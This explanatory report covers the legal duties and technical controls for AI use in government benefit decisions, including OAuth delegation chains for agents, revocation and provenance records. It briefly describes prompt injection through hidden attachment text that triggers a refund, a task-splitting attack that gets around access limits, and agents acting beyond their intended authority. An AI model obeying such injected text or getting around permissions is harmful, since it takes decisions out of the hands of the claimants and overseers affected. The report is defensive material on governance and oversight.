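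Memorandum M-25-21, issued by the Office of Management and Budget in April 2025, governs how US federal agencies use AI. It defines AI as "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety, including their access to government services. Agencies must test such systems before use, assess their impact, monitor them, train the operators and provide human oversight. They had a year to put these practices in place and must stop using systems that don't comply. But an agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice in writing, for instance if it would seriously impede critical operations.

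In January 2026, the Ministry of Digital Development and Information's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) announced guidance specifically for AI agents. The framework recommends that organisations limit an agent's autonomy and its access to tools and data, and define significant checkpoints that require human approval, as FutureCIO's *Singapore unveils new Model AI Governance Framework for agentic AI* reports. CMS's *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos* describes it as a best-practice guide. If an agent stopped a claimant's payment without human approval, the claimant could cite the framework as evidence of good practice, but not as a source of rights.

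### Records

The EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Under Article 12, the logs must help people identify risks and monitor how the system works. Articles 19 and 26 require the provider and the deployer to keep the logs they control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise.

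These rules could leave large gaps in the record of a decision. Article 12 specifies minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as live face recognition, where the log must identify the people who verified the result. A benefits scoring system could therefore comply with logs that show the time, the input and the score, but not which caseworker relied on the score or what else that caseworker read. The six-month minimum for keeping logs may also be too short. If an office refused a claim in January and deleted the logs in July, a tribunal hearing the appeal in September would not have them. The duty to choose a suitable period suggests keeping logs until the time for appeals has passed, but an office that looks only at the minimum could miss this.

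Until the AI Act's rules apply, the office has to rely on broader duties. The GDPR requires a controller to be able to demonstrate compliance and to keep a register of its processing activities. The register describes categories of data and purposes, so it might show that the office scores disability claims but contain nothing about a particular score. National rules on official files may require more. But they generally predate language models, and an office that files the final letter may not consider the rejected drafts or the summary part of the file.

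### Notice

A claimant who doesn't know that a model scored the claim is unlikely to ask about the score. Articles 13 and 14 of the GDPR therefore require the controller to disclose that it uses automated decision-making and to give meaningful information about the logic and likely consequences. The duty certainly covers decisions that fall under Article 22. Whether it also covers assisted decisions is less clear, because the articles require the information "at least in those cases".

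Article 26 of the AI Act will fill most of this gap by requiring deployers to tell people when an Annex III system makes or helps make decisions about them. In Britain, Article 22C already requires controllers to give people information about significant, solely automated decisions. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires departments to give notice before a fully or partly automated decision, through every channel they use to deliver the service. It also requires them to publish the results of their impact assessments, which helps journalists and advice organisations examine a system before anyone has received a refusal.

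US guidance is weaker on this point. A March 2024 memorandum told agencies to notify people when AI contributed to an adverse decision about them, but the later M-25-21 dropped that as a separate requirement. Agencies still publish inventories of their AI uses, which may show that an agency scores claims, but a claimant would have to find the inventory and work out whether the scoring applied to them.

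### Reasons

In the leading EU case on explanations of automated decisions, a mobile phone operator in Austria refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman known in the proceedings as CK because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found her insufficiently creditworthy. The data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of the assessment. The company had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data equal weight, and it claimed that trade secrecy excused it from saying more. The score it disclosed to her indicated very good credit standing, which did not explain the refusal.

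An Austrian court ruled against the company in October 2019, but the City of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that CK had already received enough. She went to court again, and the court appointed an expert, who thought she needed her own data, the mathematical formula, the value the company assigned her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. To let her check the explanation, the company would also have to list the scores it had produced under the same rule for the six months before and after hers.

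In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated mechanism worked and of its result. The controller must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, in a form the person can understand. Neither a formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet this requirement, but the Court suggested that it might be enough to tell CK, the data subject in the case, how much a change in her data would have changed the result. If the real profile differed from the one she had received, the company would have to explain the difference.

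In the benefits office, such an explanation might be (with invented figures) that the score was 0.31 because the summary gave the claimant's walking distance as fifty metres, and that a distance of twenty metres would have raised the score to 0.58, above the threshold of 0.5. A claimant who read this could reply that the summary left out the doctor's words "on a good day", an omission that a list of the model's weights would not have helped anyone find.

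The ruling concerns decisions that fall under Article 22. If the office can show that its caseworkers really decide, the GDPR may not oblige it to explain the score. Article 86 of the AI Act still lets a person ask the deployer for a clear explanation of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision, even if a human made it. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

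It is doubtful that anyone can use Article 86 in December 2026. The Omnibus did not change the article's starting date, so formally it has applied since 2 August 2026. But Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the rule that classifies systems as high-risk has been postponed. Article 111 also seems to exclude systems already in use until their design changes or, for public authorities, until August 2030. A claimant could argue that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III and needs no classification rule. Article 111 would still be an obstacle, so a claimant would be unwise to rely on Article 86 alone.

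Ordinary administrative law may help the claimant sooner. In Germany, an authority must normally state the main factual and legal grounds for a written decision, whether or not it used software. Section 35 of Book X of the Social Code, which applies to social benefits, makes an exception for decisions issued with automatic equipment, but only if the circumstances of the case do not call for reasons. A refusal of disability benefit almost certainly calls for them, so the office would have to explain why the claimant did not qualify. A score of 0.31 would not be a legal ground.

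British law now uses different wording. Article 22C refers to "information about decisions" and does not mention an explanation. British courts may take *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* into account, but it does not bind them because the Court decided it after Britain left the EU's legal system. Canada's directive is clearer because it requires a meaningful explanation of how and why the department reached the decision. Under the 2023 version, people who were refused a benefit received this explanation automatically at the two highest impact levels, but only on request at level II.

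### A route of challenge

For automated decisions based on a contract or consent, Article 22(3) of the GDPR guarantees at least human intervention, a chance to express one's view and a right to contest the decision. Where a law authorises the decision, that law must provide suitable safeguards. A benefits claimant would therefore need to look for the appeal procedure in the national statute. The GDPR also allows the claimant to complain to the data protection authority, go to court and seek compensation. These remedies concern the use of the claimant's data, so succeeding with one would not by itself establish entitlement to the benefit.

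Britain's Article 22C applies the same safeguards to every significant, solely automated decision, including one that a law authorises. The controller must let the person make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the decision. Police forces can withhold these safeguards for reasons such as national security, provided they reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable with meaningful human involvement.

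The EU's AI Act offers much less to someone who wants a different result. Article 85 lets anyone complain to a market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act and can investigate the scoring system but cannot award benefits. In the United States, memorandum M-25-21 tells agencies to give people affected by high-impact AI a timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate. The memorandum gives claimants no right to sue, so the Constitution offers them firmer protection. In *Goldberg v Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that the state must give welfare recipients notice with reasons, and a hearing, before it stops their payments.

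Individual appeals may do little about an error that affects everyone. Some of Robodebt's victims won at a tribunal, but the scheme continued for more than two years after the first rulings against it. If an office learns from an appeal that its summary model drops qualifying phrases such as "on a good day", it should review other refusals based on such summaries, including those of people who never appealed. Few of these laws clearly require this.

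### When a vendor holds the evidence

The government body that must explain a decision often lacks the evidence to do so. A benefits office, for example, must answer the claimant, but the vendor of the scoring model may hold the weights, test results and logs. The vendor may have built on another company's model and know little about how that company trained it. The claimant has no contract with either company.

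In the Austrian case the scoring company held the evidence, yet CK still could not obtain an explanation. The Court's ruling came more than five years after the first Austrian judgment in her favour, and it returned the case to Vienna. A public body that only buys scores is less able to explain them. Houston's school district used scores from a private company, SAS, in deciding which teachers to dismiss. SAS treated its algorithm as a trade secret, and the district could not recalculate the scores. In 2017 a US federal judge allowed the teachers' due process claim to proceed because they had no meaningful way to check for errors. He thought the proper remedy would be to overturn the district's policy while leaving the trade secret protected. The district later settled.

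That reasoning puts the burden on the public body, which chose the product and could have chosen another. The body therefore has a strong reason to obtain the evidence by contract before it buys. Article 28 of the GDPR already requires a *processor*, a company that handles personal data on a controller's behalf, to agree by contract to help the controller answer people's requests. But the processor must help only "insofar as this is possible", and the article's audit right covers data protection duties, not the quality of the model.

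Canada's directive requires more. A department that uses proprietary software must receive and keep every released version. It must also retain the right to access and test the system for an audit, investigation or court case, and to authorise outsiders to do so. Keeping old versions fits the Court of Justice's suggestion about changing the data. To find out whether a walking distance of twenty metres would have changed a score from last March, the office has to run last March's version again. A vendor that replaces its model every few weeks and keeps no old copies can't supply it.

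The EU's amended AI Act also contains duties between companies, but they do not always benefit the office. Article 25 will require the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider needs. The office, as a deployer, is not a party to that agreement. If the office uses a general-purpose system to assess eligibility, however, it can become the provider itself. The original provider must then supply documentation, disclose known failures and give targeted access for testing. The European Parliament and Council removed this duty where the original provider has clearly specified that customers may not turn its system into a high-risk one. A caseworker team that used an ordinary chatbot to assess eligibility despite such a term could leave the office with all of a provider's duties and no right to the vendor's documents.

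Regulators can sometimes obtain information that the office cannot. Article 58 of the GDPR lets a data protection authority demand information directly from a processor. In the Austrian case, the Court of Justice of the European Union rejected a national rule that generally denied access to information containing trade secrets. A controller that claims secrecy must give the material to the authority or court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. Under the amended Article 77 of the AI Act, bodies that protect fundamental rights can request documentation through the market surveillance authority, but much of it won't exist until the postponed duties apply.

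These powers work only if someone starts a case and a regulator has time for it. Even then, the claimant may learn only that an authority has seen the evidence and found nothing wrong. Contracts have different weaknesses, since a small office may have to accept a large vendor's standard terms, and if the vendor has deleted a log or gone bankrupt, damages will not recover the log. No legal duty can produce an explanation that nobody can give, and nobody may be able to explain why a language model left four words out of a summary.

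The office can test for this before signing the contract. It could ask the vendor for twenty trial refusals and try to write an explanation for each, using only the material it would receive under the contract. If it can't explain them, it should not use that system for refusals.

### The duties along the benefits office's chain

The table assumes that EU law applies, that the office bought its models before December 2027, and that nobody significantly changes their design. "2030" means 2 August 2030, the deadline for public authorities' existing high-risk systems to comply. A system first sold on or after 2 December 2027 would have to comply from the start.

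| Link in the chain | Duty | Who owes it | Applies in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting up the service | Have a law that permits any fully automated decision and the use of health data in it (GDPR Article 22) | Office, relying on the legislature | Yes |
| Receiving the claim | Disclose automated decision-making and its logic (GDPR Articles 13 and 14) | Office | Yes, for solely automated decisions |
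| Receiving the claim | Tell claimants that a high-risk system assists with decisions (AI Act Article 26) | Office | No, 2030 |
| Summary model | Document why the model is not high-risk, if claiming the exemption (AI Act Article 6) | Vendor | No, 2030 at the latest |
| Scoring model | Build in logging and the means of human oversight (AI Act Articles 12 and 14) | Vendor | No, 2030 |
| Scoring model | Keep the logs for at least six months (AI Act Articles 19 and 26) | Vendor and office, each for the logs it controls | No, 2030 |
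| Caseworker's approval | Assign oversight to someone with competence, training, authority and support (AI Act Article 26) | Office | No, 2030 |
| Refusal letter | State the factual and legal grounds (national administrative law) | Office | Yes, subject to national exceptions |
| Payment agent | Avoid stopping a payment without a human decision, unless a law allows it (GDPR Article 22) | Office | Yes |
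| Claimant's request for an explanation | Explain the procedure and principles actually applied (GDPR Article 15) | Office, with the vendor's help under Article 28 | Yes, for solely automated decisions |
| Claimant's request for an explanation | Explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision (AI Act Article 86) | Office | Doubtful, 2030 at the latest |
| Challenge | Provide the safeguards in the authorising law (GDPR Article 22) and any appeal under national law | Office | Yes |
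| Regulator's investigation | Give the data protection authority the information it needs (GDPR Article 58) | Office and vendor | Yes |

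## Passing authority to AI agents in a form that can be checked

Unless a law allows otherwise, the benefits office may stop a payment only after a human has decided to stop it. But an agent sends the instruction, and a payment system carries it out. If the instruction includes only the agent's password, the payment system can't distinguish an instruction that a caseworker approved from one that the agent produced by mistake.

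Computer security can partly solve this problem by attaching the caseworker's authority to the instruction as a signed record, which the receiving system checks before acting. The record carries access permissions, which are narrower than legal power. An administrator can give an agent permission to approve claims, but if the statute reserves approval for officials, that permission has no legal effect. Bucci and Lu, in *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, distinguish what a system is able to do from what it has a right to do, and warn that without explicit controls, systems act up to the limit of their abilities.

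### From the caseworker to the agent

When a caseworker logs in, the login service confirms who she is and issues an identity token, a small file with a digital signature that lets other systems detect a forgery. The agent needs its own identity too, because if ten agents share one service account, the log can't show which of them acted.

South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, propose extending OpenID Connect, a widely used login protocol, to cover agents. In their design, the user logs in and registers the agent with the login service. The agent gets its own identity token, which can include documentation of its abilities and known limitations. The user then signs a delegation token authorising the agent to act for her. This token refers to both her identity token and the agent's, for instance by including a hash (a short fingerprint computed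 from a file) of each, so nobody can attach her authorisation to a different agent without being detected.

The delegation token also sets limits. It should have an expiry time, or an address where other systems can check whether the user has withdrawn it. It can limit tasks, such as drafting a refusal letter, or resources, such as the folders the agent may open. Resource limits are easier to enforce, because ordinary software can compare each request with a list. Tasks are often too open-ended for a list, but South and colleagues advise against relying on plain-English instructions to the agent to limit them. A phrase such as "sensitive data" is ambiguous, and hidden text in a document can override an instruction. If the file store blocks access to other claimants' folders, the block still works when the agent has been misled.

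Their compromise is to have a language model translate the user's plain-language instruction into formal rules, which the user reviews before they take effect. They leave the reliability of the translation to future work. The review also gives the caseworker one more AI output to check, and if she only skims the rules, she could grant the agent more authority than she meant to.

Each time the agent tries to do something, the receiving system should check the signature, the expiry time, the scope and whether the user has withdrawn the grant. Checking only at login would miss later changes. If the system can't complete the check, for example because of a network failure, Bucci and Lu want it to refuse the agent's request.

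Tallam (2026), in *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, describes two faults in a commercial platform. When the software failed to tie a user's session to one workspace, it silently fell back on the user's general login, which gave broader access. The platform also reported that a user had entered a workspace successfully when it had failed to confine the session there. Nobody had attacked the platform. Its engineers fixed both faults by making the request fail instead. These are anecdotes from a single system, but the mistake is easy to make, since engineers usually want a service to keep running when part of it breaks.

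### Whose name the log shows

OAuth 2.0 is a common protocol that lets one service act for a user at another without knowing the user's password. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693; Jones, 2020) extends the protocol so that software can exchange one token for another, typically when a service has to call another service. It sets out two ways to do this.

With *impersonation*, the agent receives a token that makes it indistinguishable from the user within the token's limits. The log might show that caseworker 7 opened file 4411 at 10:01, but a reader couldn't tell whether she or the agent opened it. With *delegation*, the agent keeps its own identity and the token identifies both the agent and the user, so the log can show that the mail agent opened the file on behalf of caseworker 7.

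Impersonation in this sense is a legitimate option and suits older systems designed to take one name per request, but it is a poor choice for an office that wants to trace decisions. If a caseworker were accused of looking up a neighbour's medical file, neither she nor the office could show whether she or the agent had opened it.

The choice depends on technical details that a manager may never see. Software requesting a new token must send a *subject token*, which identifies the person it is acting for. It may add an *actor token*, which identifies whoever will act. Delegation is impossible without an actor token. Even with one, the authorization server, which issues the tokens, can leave the actor out of the new token. A vendor's use of OAuth therefore doesn't guarantee that an office's logs will distinguish staff from agents.

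In a delegated token, an entry called "act" identifies the actor. If one agent passes work to another, the server can nest "act" entries, with the current actor outermost and the earliest innermost. Under the standard, the earlier actors are "informational only", and the receiving system must not consider them when it decides whether to allow a request.

That rule makes sense because the file store receives its request from the mail agent and may have no information about the agent that came before. The "act" entries also contain identities but no expiry times or permissions, so there is nothing in them to enforce. As a result, the history in the token doesn't limit what any agent can do. Any narrowing of permissions has to happen when the authorization server issues the token, and the standard leaves that to the server's own policy.

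### Three sets of permissions

Suppose the benefits office introduces an orchestrating agent that assembles each claim and hands parts of the work to sub-agents, including a mail agent that the post room already uses. The permissions in this example are invented.

| Link in the chain | Its own permissions | Authority left at this point |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworker | Read, draft, approve | Read, draft, approve |
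| Orchestrating agent | Read, draft | Read, draft |
| Mail agent | Read, send | Read |

The last column follows a rule in *SARC*, the proposed governance framework for AI agents. The authority available at any link is the intersection of the permissions of everyone in the chain so far:

{read, draft, approve} ∩ {read, draft} ∩ {read, send} = {read}

Each new link in the chain can remove permissions but never add any. If no permissions remain, the work stops. Although sending letters is the mail agent's main function, it cannot send one in this chain because neither the caseworker nor the orchestrating agent had that permission to pass on.

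The token that the mail agent presents to the file store could look like this:

```json
{
  "iss": "benefits-office-login",
  "aud": "claims-file-store",
  "sub": "caseworker-7",
  "scope": "read",
  "exp": 1796119500,
  "act": {
    "sub": "mail-agent",
    "act": {
      "sub": "orchestrating-agent"
    }
  }
}
```

The first two lines identify the issuer and the system that should accept the token. The outer "sub" is the person on whose behalf the agent acts, and "exp" gives the expiry time, 10:05 UTC on 1 December 2026, in seconds since the start of 1970. The file store takes account of the caseworker, the scope and the mail agent, and ignores the orchestrating agent.

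Someone who reads this token later can't tell that "read" is what remained after two rounds of narrowing. *SARC* requires a log entry, called an attribution tuple, that would show this. In this example, the entry would list the whole chain from caseworker 7 to the mail agent, with the orchestrating agent as planner, the mail agent as executor and "read" as the remaining authority. It would also include the result of each rule checked, such as a rule that the claim must belong to caseworker 7. The log keeps these entries in a tree, so a reader can follow each branch back to the person who started it.

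Calculating a chain's authority has no effect unless tools enforce the result. Suppose the post room's system checks only the mail agent's service account, which has permission to send. The letter goes out under a valid login even though the chain had authority only to read. *SARC* requires tools to apply the authority of the whole chain instead of the agent's own, which may mean modifying older government systems that recognise only service accounts.

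There is still little evidence that such a design works. In *SARC*'s own simulation of a procurement task, repeated with 50 random seeds, no action broke a hard rule as long as the rules were exact. The paper presents this as a test of the mechanism under controlled assumptions, not as an estimate of performance in a real office.

To send its letters, the office could add "send" to the permissions of the caseworker and the orchestrating agent, but that gives her account a power she may never use by hand, and anyone who steals her login gets it too. Alternatively, a post-room officer who already has the permission could start a separate chain for sending approved letters. The logs would then show more accurately that one person was behind the decision and another behind the posting. Some actions, such as writing off a large overpayment, need two people. *SARC* requires the authority of both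 by default, and a designer who wants either one to be enough has to declare it.

### Revoking the middle grant

At 10:02 a supervisor finds that the orchestrating agent has been mixing up two claimants' files and revokes the agent's grant. Under *SARC*'s rule, the mail agent immediately loses its authority to read, because the orchestrating agent now contributes an empty set to the intersection. The caseworker keeps her own permissions and can open the file herself.

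RFC 8693 doesn't guarantee this result. An exchange is a one-time event that creates no tight link between the old token and the new one. An authorization server can pass a revocation on to later tokens, but the standard doesn't require it to. In the example, the mail agent's token still has a valid signature and three minutes left, and the file store ignores the orchestrating agent. If the mail agent opens 20 files a minute, it can open another 60 before the token expires.

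Shorter token lifetimes help, but less as agents get faster. Tallam cites an analysis by Vladyslav Parakhin, who found that under time limits the number of unauthorised actions grows with the agent's speed multiplied by the token's lifetime. Limiting the number of uses caps unauthorised actions at any speed. With a five-minute token, an agent that opens 20 files a minute could open at most 100 after a revocation, and one that opens 200 a minute could open 1,000. If the token allows only ten uses, neither agent can open more than ten files.

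The file store could also check the token with the authorization server at every request. This adds a message each time, and if the office follows the rule of refusing whatever it can't check, all work stops when the server is down. Tallam treats the timing of the check as a policy choice that an organisation should make deliberately. A check at the start of a task misses later revocations. Checking at each access catches them but may halt the task halfway. A check just before delivery can keep an unauthorised result from the user, but the agents will already have done the work.

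A revocation can also arrive while an action is running. Bucci and Lu consider this unavoidable and want organisations to decide in advance whether such an action may finish and how to record it. The decision hardly matters when an agent is reading a file, but a payment stopped by mistake could leave a claimant without money for rent.

Revoking a permission does not correct work that agents have already produced. If the orchestrating agent had been confusing the two files since Monday, some of the wrong details may already be in summaries, scores and letters. Tallam would require a system to be able to find every later result that depended on an improper access. This requires a record of the information used to produce each output, which permission tokens do not contain.

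### Standards still in progress

No finished standard covers the whole path from a person through several agents to an action. Three drafts submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the OAuth standards, are meant to fill gaps in RFC 8693. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) points out that OAuth has no interoperable rules for preserving and validating a delegation path when one token replaces another. It defines six formats, some disclosing the full chain and others only part of it. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a common way of representing actors across several types of token, including what type of entity each actor is.

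*OAuth Actor Receipts* addresses a weakness in nested chains of actors. The system receiving the chain has to trust that whoever issued the latest token copied it faithfully. In the benefits office, a badly configured server could drop the orchestrating agent, making it look as if the caseworker had instructed the mail agent directly. Separately signed evidence of each earlier step would expose the omission.

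All three are individual drafts, which anyone may submit and which have no formal standing at the IETF. The June version of the draft by Prasad and colleagues expires on 17 December 2026 unless they renew it.

In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is at an earlier stage. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked for comments on a possible demonstration project in a February concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. They asked basic questions, such as how an agent can prove its authority for a specific action and how to tie that action back to a human's authorisation. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo (2026) in the listing for a November conference session, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. The project page of NCCoE, the NIST centre responsible, is titled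 *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. It summarises the comments and still invites more, and it now refers to "SI agents", short for "Super Intelligence". The planned practice guide has not appeared. The project will begin with agents inside an organisation and leave out external agents from untrusted sources, so at first it won't help an office when a claimant's own AI agent files an appeal.

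Bucci and Lu wrote their report for the Decentralized Identity Foundation, an industry body that develops identity specifications. The report's concepts are useful, but it is a version 0.1 pre-draft with only placeholder text for an abstract.

An office that signs a contract in December 2026 can already require delegation tokens under RFC 8693. But it would have to write its own rules for narrowing and revoking authority, and another agency's system may not support them.

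### What a valid grant proves

The grievance office in India shows the limits of these checks. Its action agent had permission to refund up to 5,000 rupees, and text hidden in an attachment led the agents to request a refund of exactly that amount. Even if the office had given each agent an identity and a signed grant, with the grants narrowing at each step, the refund would have passed every check as long as the grants still allowed refunds of that amount. The log would have shown a complete chain of authority back to the tahsildar, even though the tahsildar had never considered the case.

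A valid grant is evidence that the holder of a particular account or key permitted a class of actions, and that this action belonged to that class when the system checked. It can't establish that the person considered the claim or wanted this result. Bucci and Lu add that a technical permission usually omits some of the purposes and conditions of the original authority, so a system can stay within its permissions and still do something the person didn't intend.

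An office can get closer to the person's intention by having her approve one exact action. *Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026) describes such a design for payments. The system computes a hash of a transaction's full details, a person approves that hash, and a single-use credential then permits only that transaction. For a refusal, the hash could cover the claimant's number, the instruction to stop payment, the date and the text of the letter. If one word of the letter changed after approval, the hash would no longer match and the system would not act. The authors are executives of ChainIT, whose architecture they describe, so their claims need independent testing.

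In *Pintarich*, the Australian tax case, such a system would have tied the officer's approval to the exact letter sent under the Deputy Commissioner's name. But it would not have made the officer read the letter, so the tax office could have had strong evidence that he approved a text he had never opened.

Exact approval also takes time. If the agents asked for three approvals per claim and each took a minute, they would use three of the caseworker's 8.4 minutes for that claim. South and colleagues warn of "prompt fatigue", in which people who receive frequent requests start granting them without reviewing them properly.

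The obvious workaround is to grant authority broadly. For example, a caseworker might sign a permission at nine in the morning for agents to process the day's forty claims. Every refusal that day then traces back to her valid signature, though she signed before seeing any of the files. The trace correctly shows that she delegated the work, but it doesn't prove that she decided the claims herself. Broad grants are hard to avoid altogether because people often can't predict what an agent will need to do. Booth and colleagues list this among their open questions.

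Blackburn and colleagues combine the two approaches. An agent acts alone within set limits, and a person must approve anything outside them, such as a new payee, a higher value or an irreversible payment. A benefits office would need different limits. A limit based on the amount paid out would let an agent stop a payment without approval, because stopping it costs the office nothing. A limit based on the harm to the claimant would require exact approval for every refusal and leave routine awards to the broader grant of authority.

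### Outputs that combine data

Permissions usually apply to one access at a time, but an AI output may draw on many. Suppose a payments clerk is allowed to see claimants' appointment dates and travel receipts but not their diagnoses. One sub-agent reads the dates, another reads the receipts, and a third combines them and writes that the claimant visits a psychiatric clinic every Tuesday. The intersection of permissions allows each access, yet the clerk has learned something that the office meant to keep from her.

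Tallam calls this *aggregation inference*. It is part of a wider problem, *authorization propagation*: how to keep access limits intact while agents delegate tasks, retrieve data and combine results. The problem would remain even if nobody could trick an agent with hidden text. People who protect statistical databases and classified files have long faced a version of it. AI agents make it harder because they may find new sources as they work, and nobody can specify in advance what a language model will infer from them. Tallam cites an attack that split a forbidden result into harmless-looking subtasks, with a 71 per cent success rate across 14 business scenarios.

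Tallam derives seven requirements for a sufficient system and finds no existing framework that meets them all. Several restate the steps of delegation, such as separate identities for agents, explicit grants and a check at every retrieval. Another requires that an organisation be able to define which sources may be combined for which person, and enforce this before the result reaches that person. Tallam doesn't claim to have solved the problem in general. A rule about combinations covers only those that somebody anticipated, and the designer of the clerk's permissions evidently did not anticipate the use of travel receipts.

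Narrow permissions can cause the opposite failure, where the output omits something the decision-maker needed. In Tallam's example, an analyst asks for a summary of liabilities that could change a company's valuation. The retrieval agent cannot open the restricted workspace that contains a memo about one of them, so the analyst may receive a partial summary that looks complete. In the benefits office, stricter rules might stop a sub-agent from reading a psychiatrist's report. The summary would then omit the condition, and the caseworker might refuse the claim without knowing that the report existed.

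The summary should therefore list any document that the agent couldn't open, but this notice may not be enough. In a hypothetical example from South and colleagues, an agent that can process only text prepares a diagnosis without a specialist's video assessment. It adds its standard caveat that it did not use all the available information, and the physician overlooks the caveat. The benefits office would do better to hold the claim until someone with access to the psychiatrist's report has read it.

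## Recording what each AI output was based on

A delegation token can show that a model had permission to open a claimant's medical file, but not which version of the model wrote the summary, what instructions the model had, or what the file contained that day. The benefits office needs a decision record for that, and has to create it during the work because much of the evidence later disappears or changes.

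### A record for one claim

Suppose the doctor's report in file 4411 states that the claimant can walk fifty metres on a good day. A usable record of the refusal might look like this (the details are invented).

| Item | What the office stores | File 4411 |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs and sources | An exact copy of each document, who supplied it and when | Doctor's report, three pages, received 17 November |
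| Model and version | The exact release that ran, and its settings | Summary model, release 4.2 |
| Instructions | Everything the model was told, including standing instructions | Template 17, with a limit of 200 words |
| Tool results | What each search or database returned at that moment | Earnings database: no earnings |
| Output | The text or score before anyone edited it | "The claimant can walk fifty metres" |
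| Human edits | Each change and who made it | Caseworker 7 corrected the appeal deadline in the letter |
| Approval | Who approved which version, and under what delegation | Caseworker 7, letter version 2, delegation of March 2025 |
| Time | The time of each event, from one clock | Summary 09:52, approval 10:04 |
| Protection | Evidence that nobody has altered the record since | Daily hash lodged with the auditor |

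The office would fill in the first five items separately for the summary, the score and the letter. Instructions are easy to forget to record, but the 200-word limit might help explain why the summary left out the words "on a good day". In *Pintarich*, the Australian tax case, the officer could not explain how a sentence about interest had got into his letter. A stored copy of the template and the details he typed into it would probably have shown how.

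To protect the record, the office can compute a hash of each entry together with the hash of the entry before it. Anyone who later changes an old entry then has to recompute every hash from that entry onward. An administrator who controls the whole log could do that, so someone outside the office should hold a copy of the latest hash. This exposes later tampering, but it doesn't detect entries that were false from the start or were never made.

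### Drawing the claim in PROV

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), a web standards body, published the PROV vocabulary in 2013 so that different systems could exchange provenance records. PROV has three basic terms. An *entity* is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a document or a score. An edited letter is a new entity. An *activity* takes place over time and uses or produces entities. An *agent* bears some responsibility for an activity or an entity. It can be a person, an organisation or any software, so the term is broader than "AI agent".

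In PROV, the refusal in file 4411 looks like this:

```text
refusal decision
   | wasGeneratedBy
approval ----- wasAssociatedWith --> caseworker 7
   |                                   | actedOnBehalfOf
   | used                            head of service
draft letter
   | wasGeneratedBy
drafting ----- wasAssociatedWith --> letter model
   | used
score of 0.31
   | wasGeneratedBy
scoring ------ wasAssociatedWith --> scoring model
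   | used
summary
   | wasGeneratedBy
summarising -- wasAssociatedWith --> summary model
   | used
doctor's report -- wasAttributedTo --> doctor
```

The left-hand side, read downwards, goes back in time from the decision to the medical evidence. The approval has a single "used" line, to the draft letter. If caseworker 7 had also opened the doctor's report, a second line would connect the approval to the report. A tribunal could therefore quickly see that the office has no record of her opening it, although a line would show only that she opened the report, not that she read it.

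The drawing connects whole documents, so it doesn't show that the summary left out four words from the report. The office could treat each statement as an entity and link it to the sentence it came from. Linking every statement could require hundreds of links per claim, so the office might link only the facts that most affect the score, such as walking distance.

PROV also doesn't collect information itself. Software or staff have to supply each line, and a wrong line looks as well-formed as a correct one.

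### Signed credentials and copied text

The office's database is of little use to someone who only has the letter. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media organisations, publishes a standard for attaching provenance records to files. The record, called a manifest, can state which software made the file, which other files went into it and whether AI generated any of it. The signer adds a hash of the content to the manifest before signing it, so verification fails if someone later changes the content.

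A tribunal could use such a credential to confirm that a PDF was the version the office issued, without access to the office's systems. The office could do the same with a signed medical report from a hospital.

Credentials work badly for text that people copy. If a caseworker pastes a paragraph from a signed PDF into an email, the manifest isn't copied with it. Software can hide a credential in the text as invisible characters, but other programs may strip them out, and retyping removes them. Even if the characters remain, a signature over the full text won't match a single sentence taken from it. Readers also can't infer much about where a paragraph came from when it has no credential, since most ordinary documents have none.

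A valid signature can't establish that the content is true. If an office signs a letter containing an invented fact, the signature only makes it easier to prove who issued the letter.

### How outputs lose their origin

Copying obscures the source of a text even when nobody uses credentials. The clipboard transfers characters and perhaps some formatting, and the receiving document's edit history names the person who pasted them. A colleague who reads that history six months later will reasonably think that this person wrote the passage. An office can require a source beside every factual claim, but staff in a hurry will sometimes leave it out.

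Summaries lose doubts differently, because they have to omit most of the original, and a phrase such as "on a good day" is short, seems minor and can be cut without making the sentence ungrammatical. The model may lack information about which details matter under the benefit rules. Later steps work from the summary, so they cannot recover the phrase. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* calls this "qualification attrition" and distinguishes it from shortening, since a brief summary can preserve the important doubts and a long report can bury them. The argument is conceptual, with no measurements of how often this happens. The office could have the summary model list doubts and missing evidence in a separate field, with a page reference for each, but the model can get those wrong too.

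A vendor may change a model without notice. An office usually reaches the model through an interface, using a name that may refer to whichever release the vendor currently offers. The vendor can replace that release, or alter the hidden instructions and filters around it, without changing the name. A log that contains only the product name could therefore cover several different systems. Where the vendor allows it, the office should request a fixed release and store the version identifier returned with each answer.

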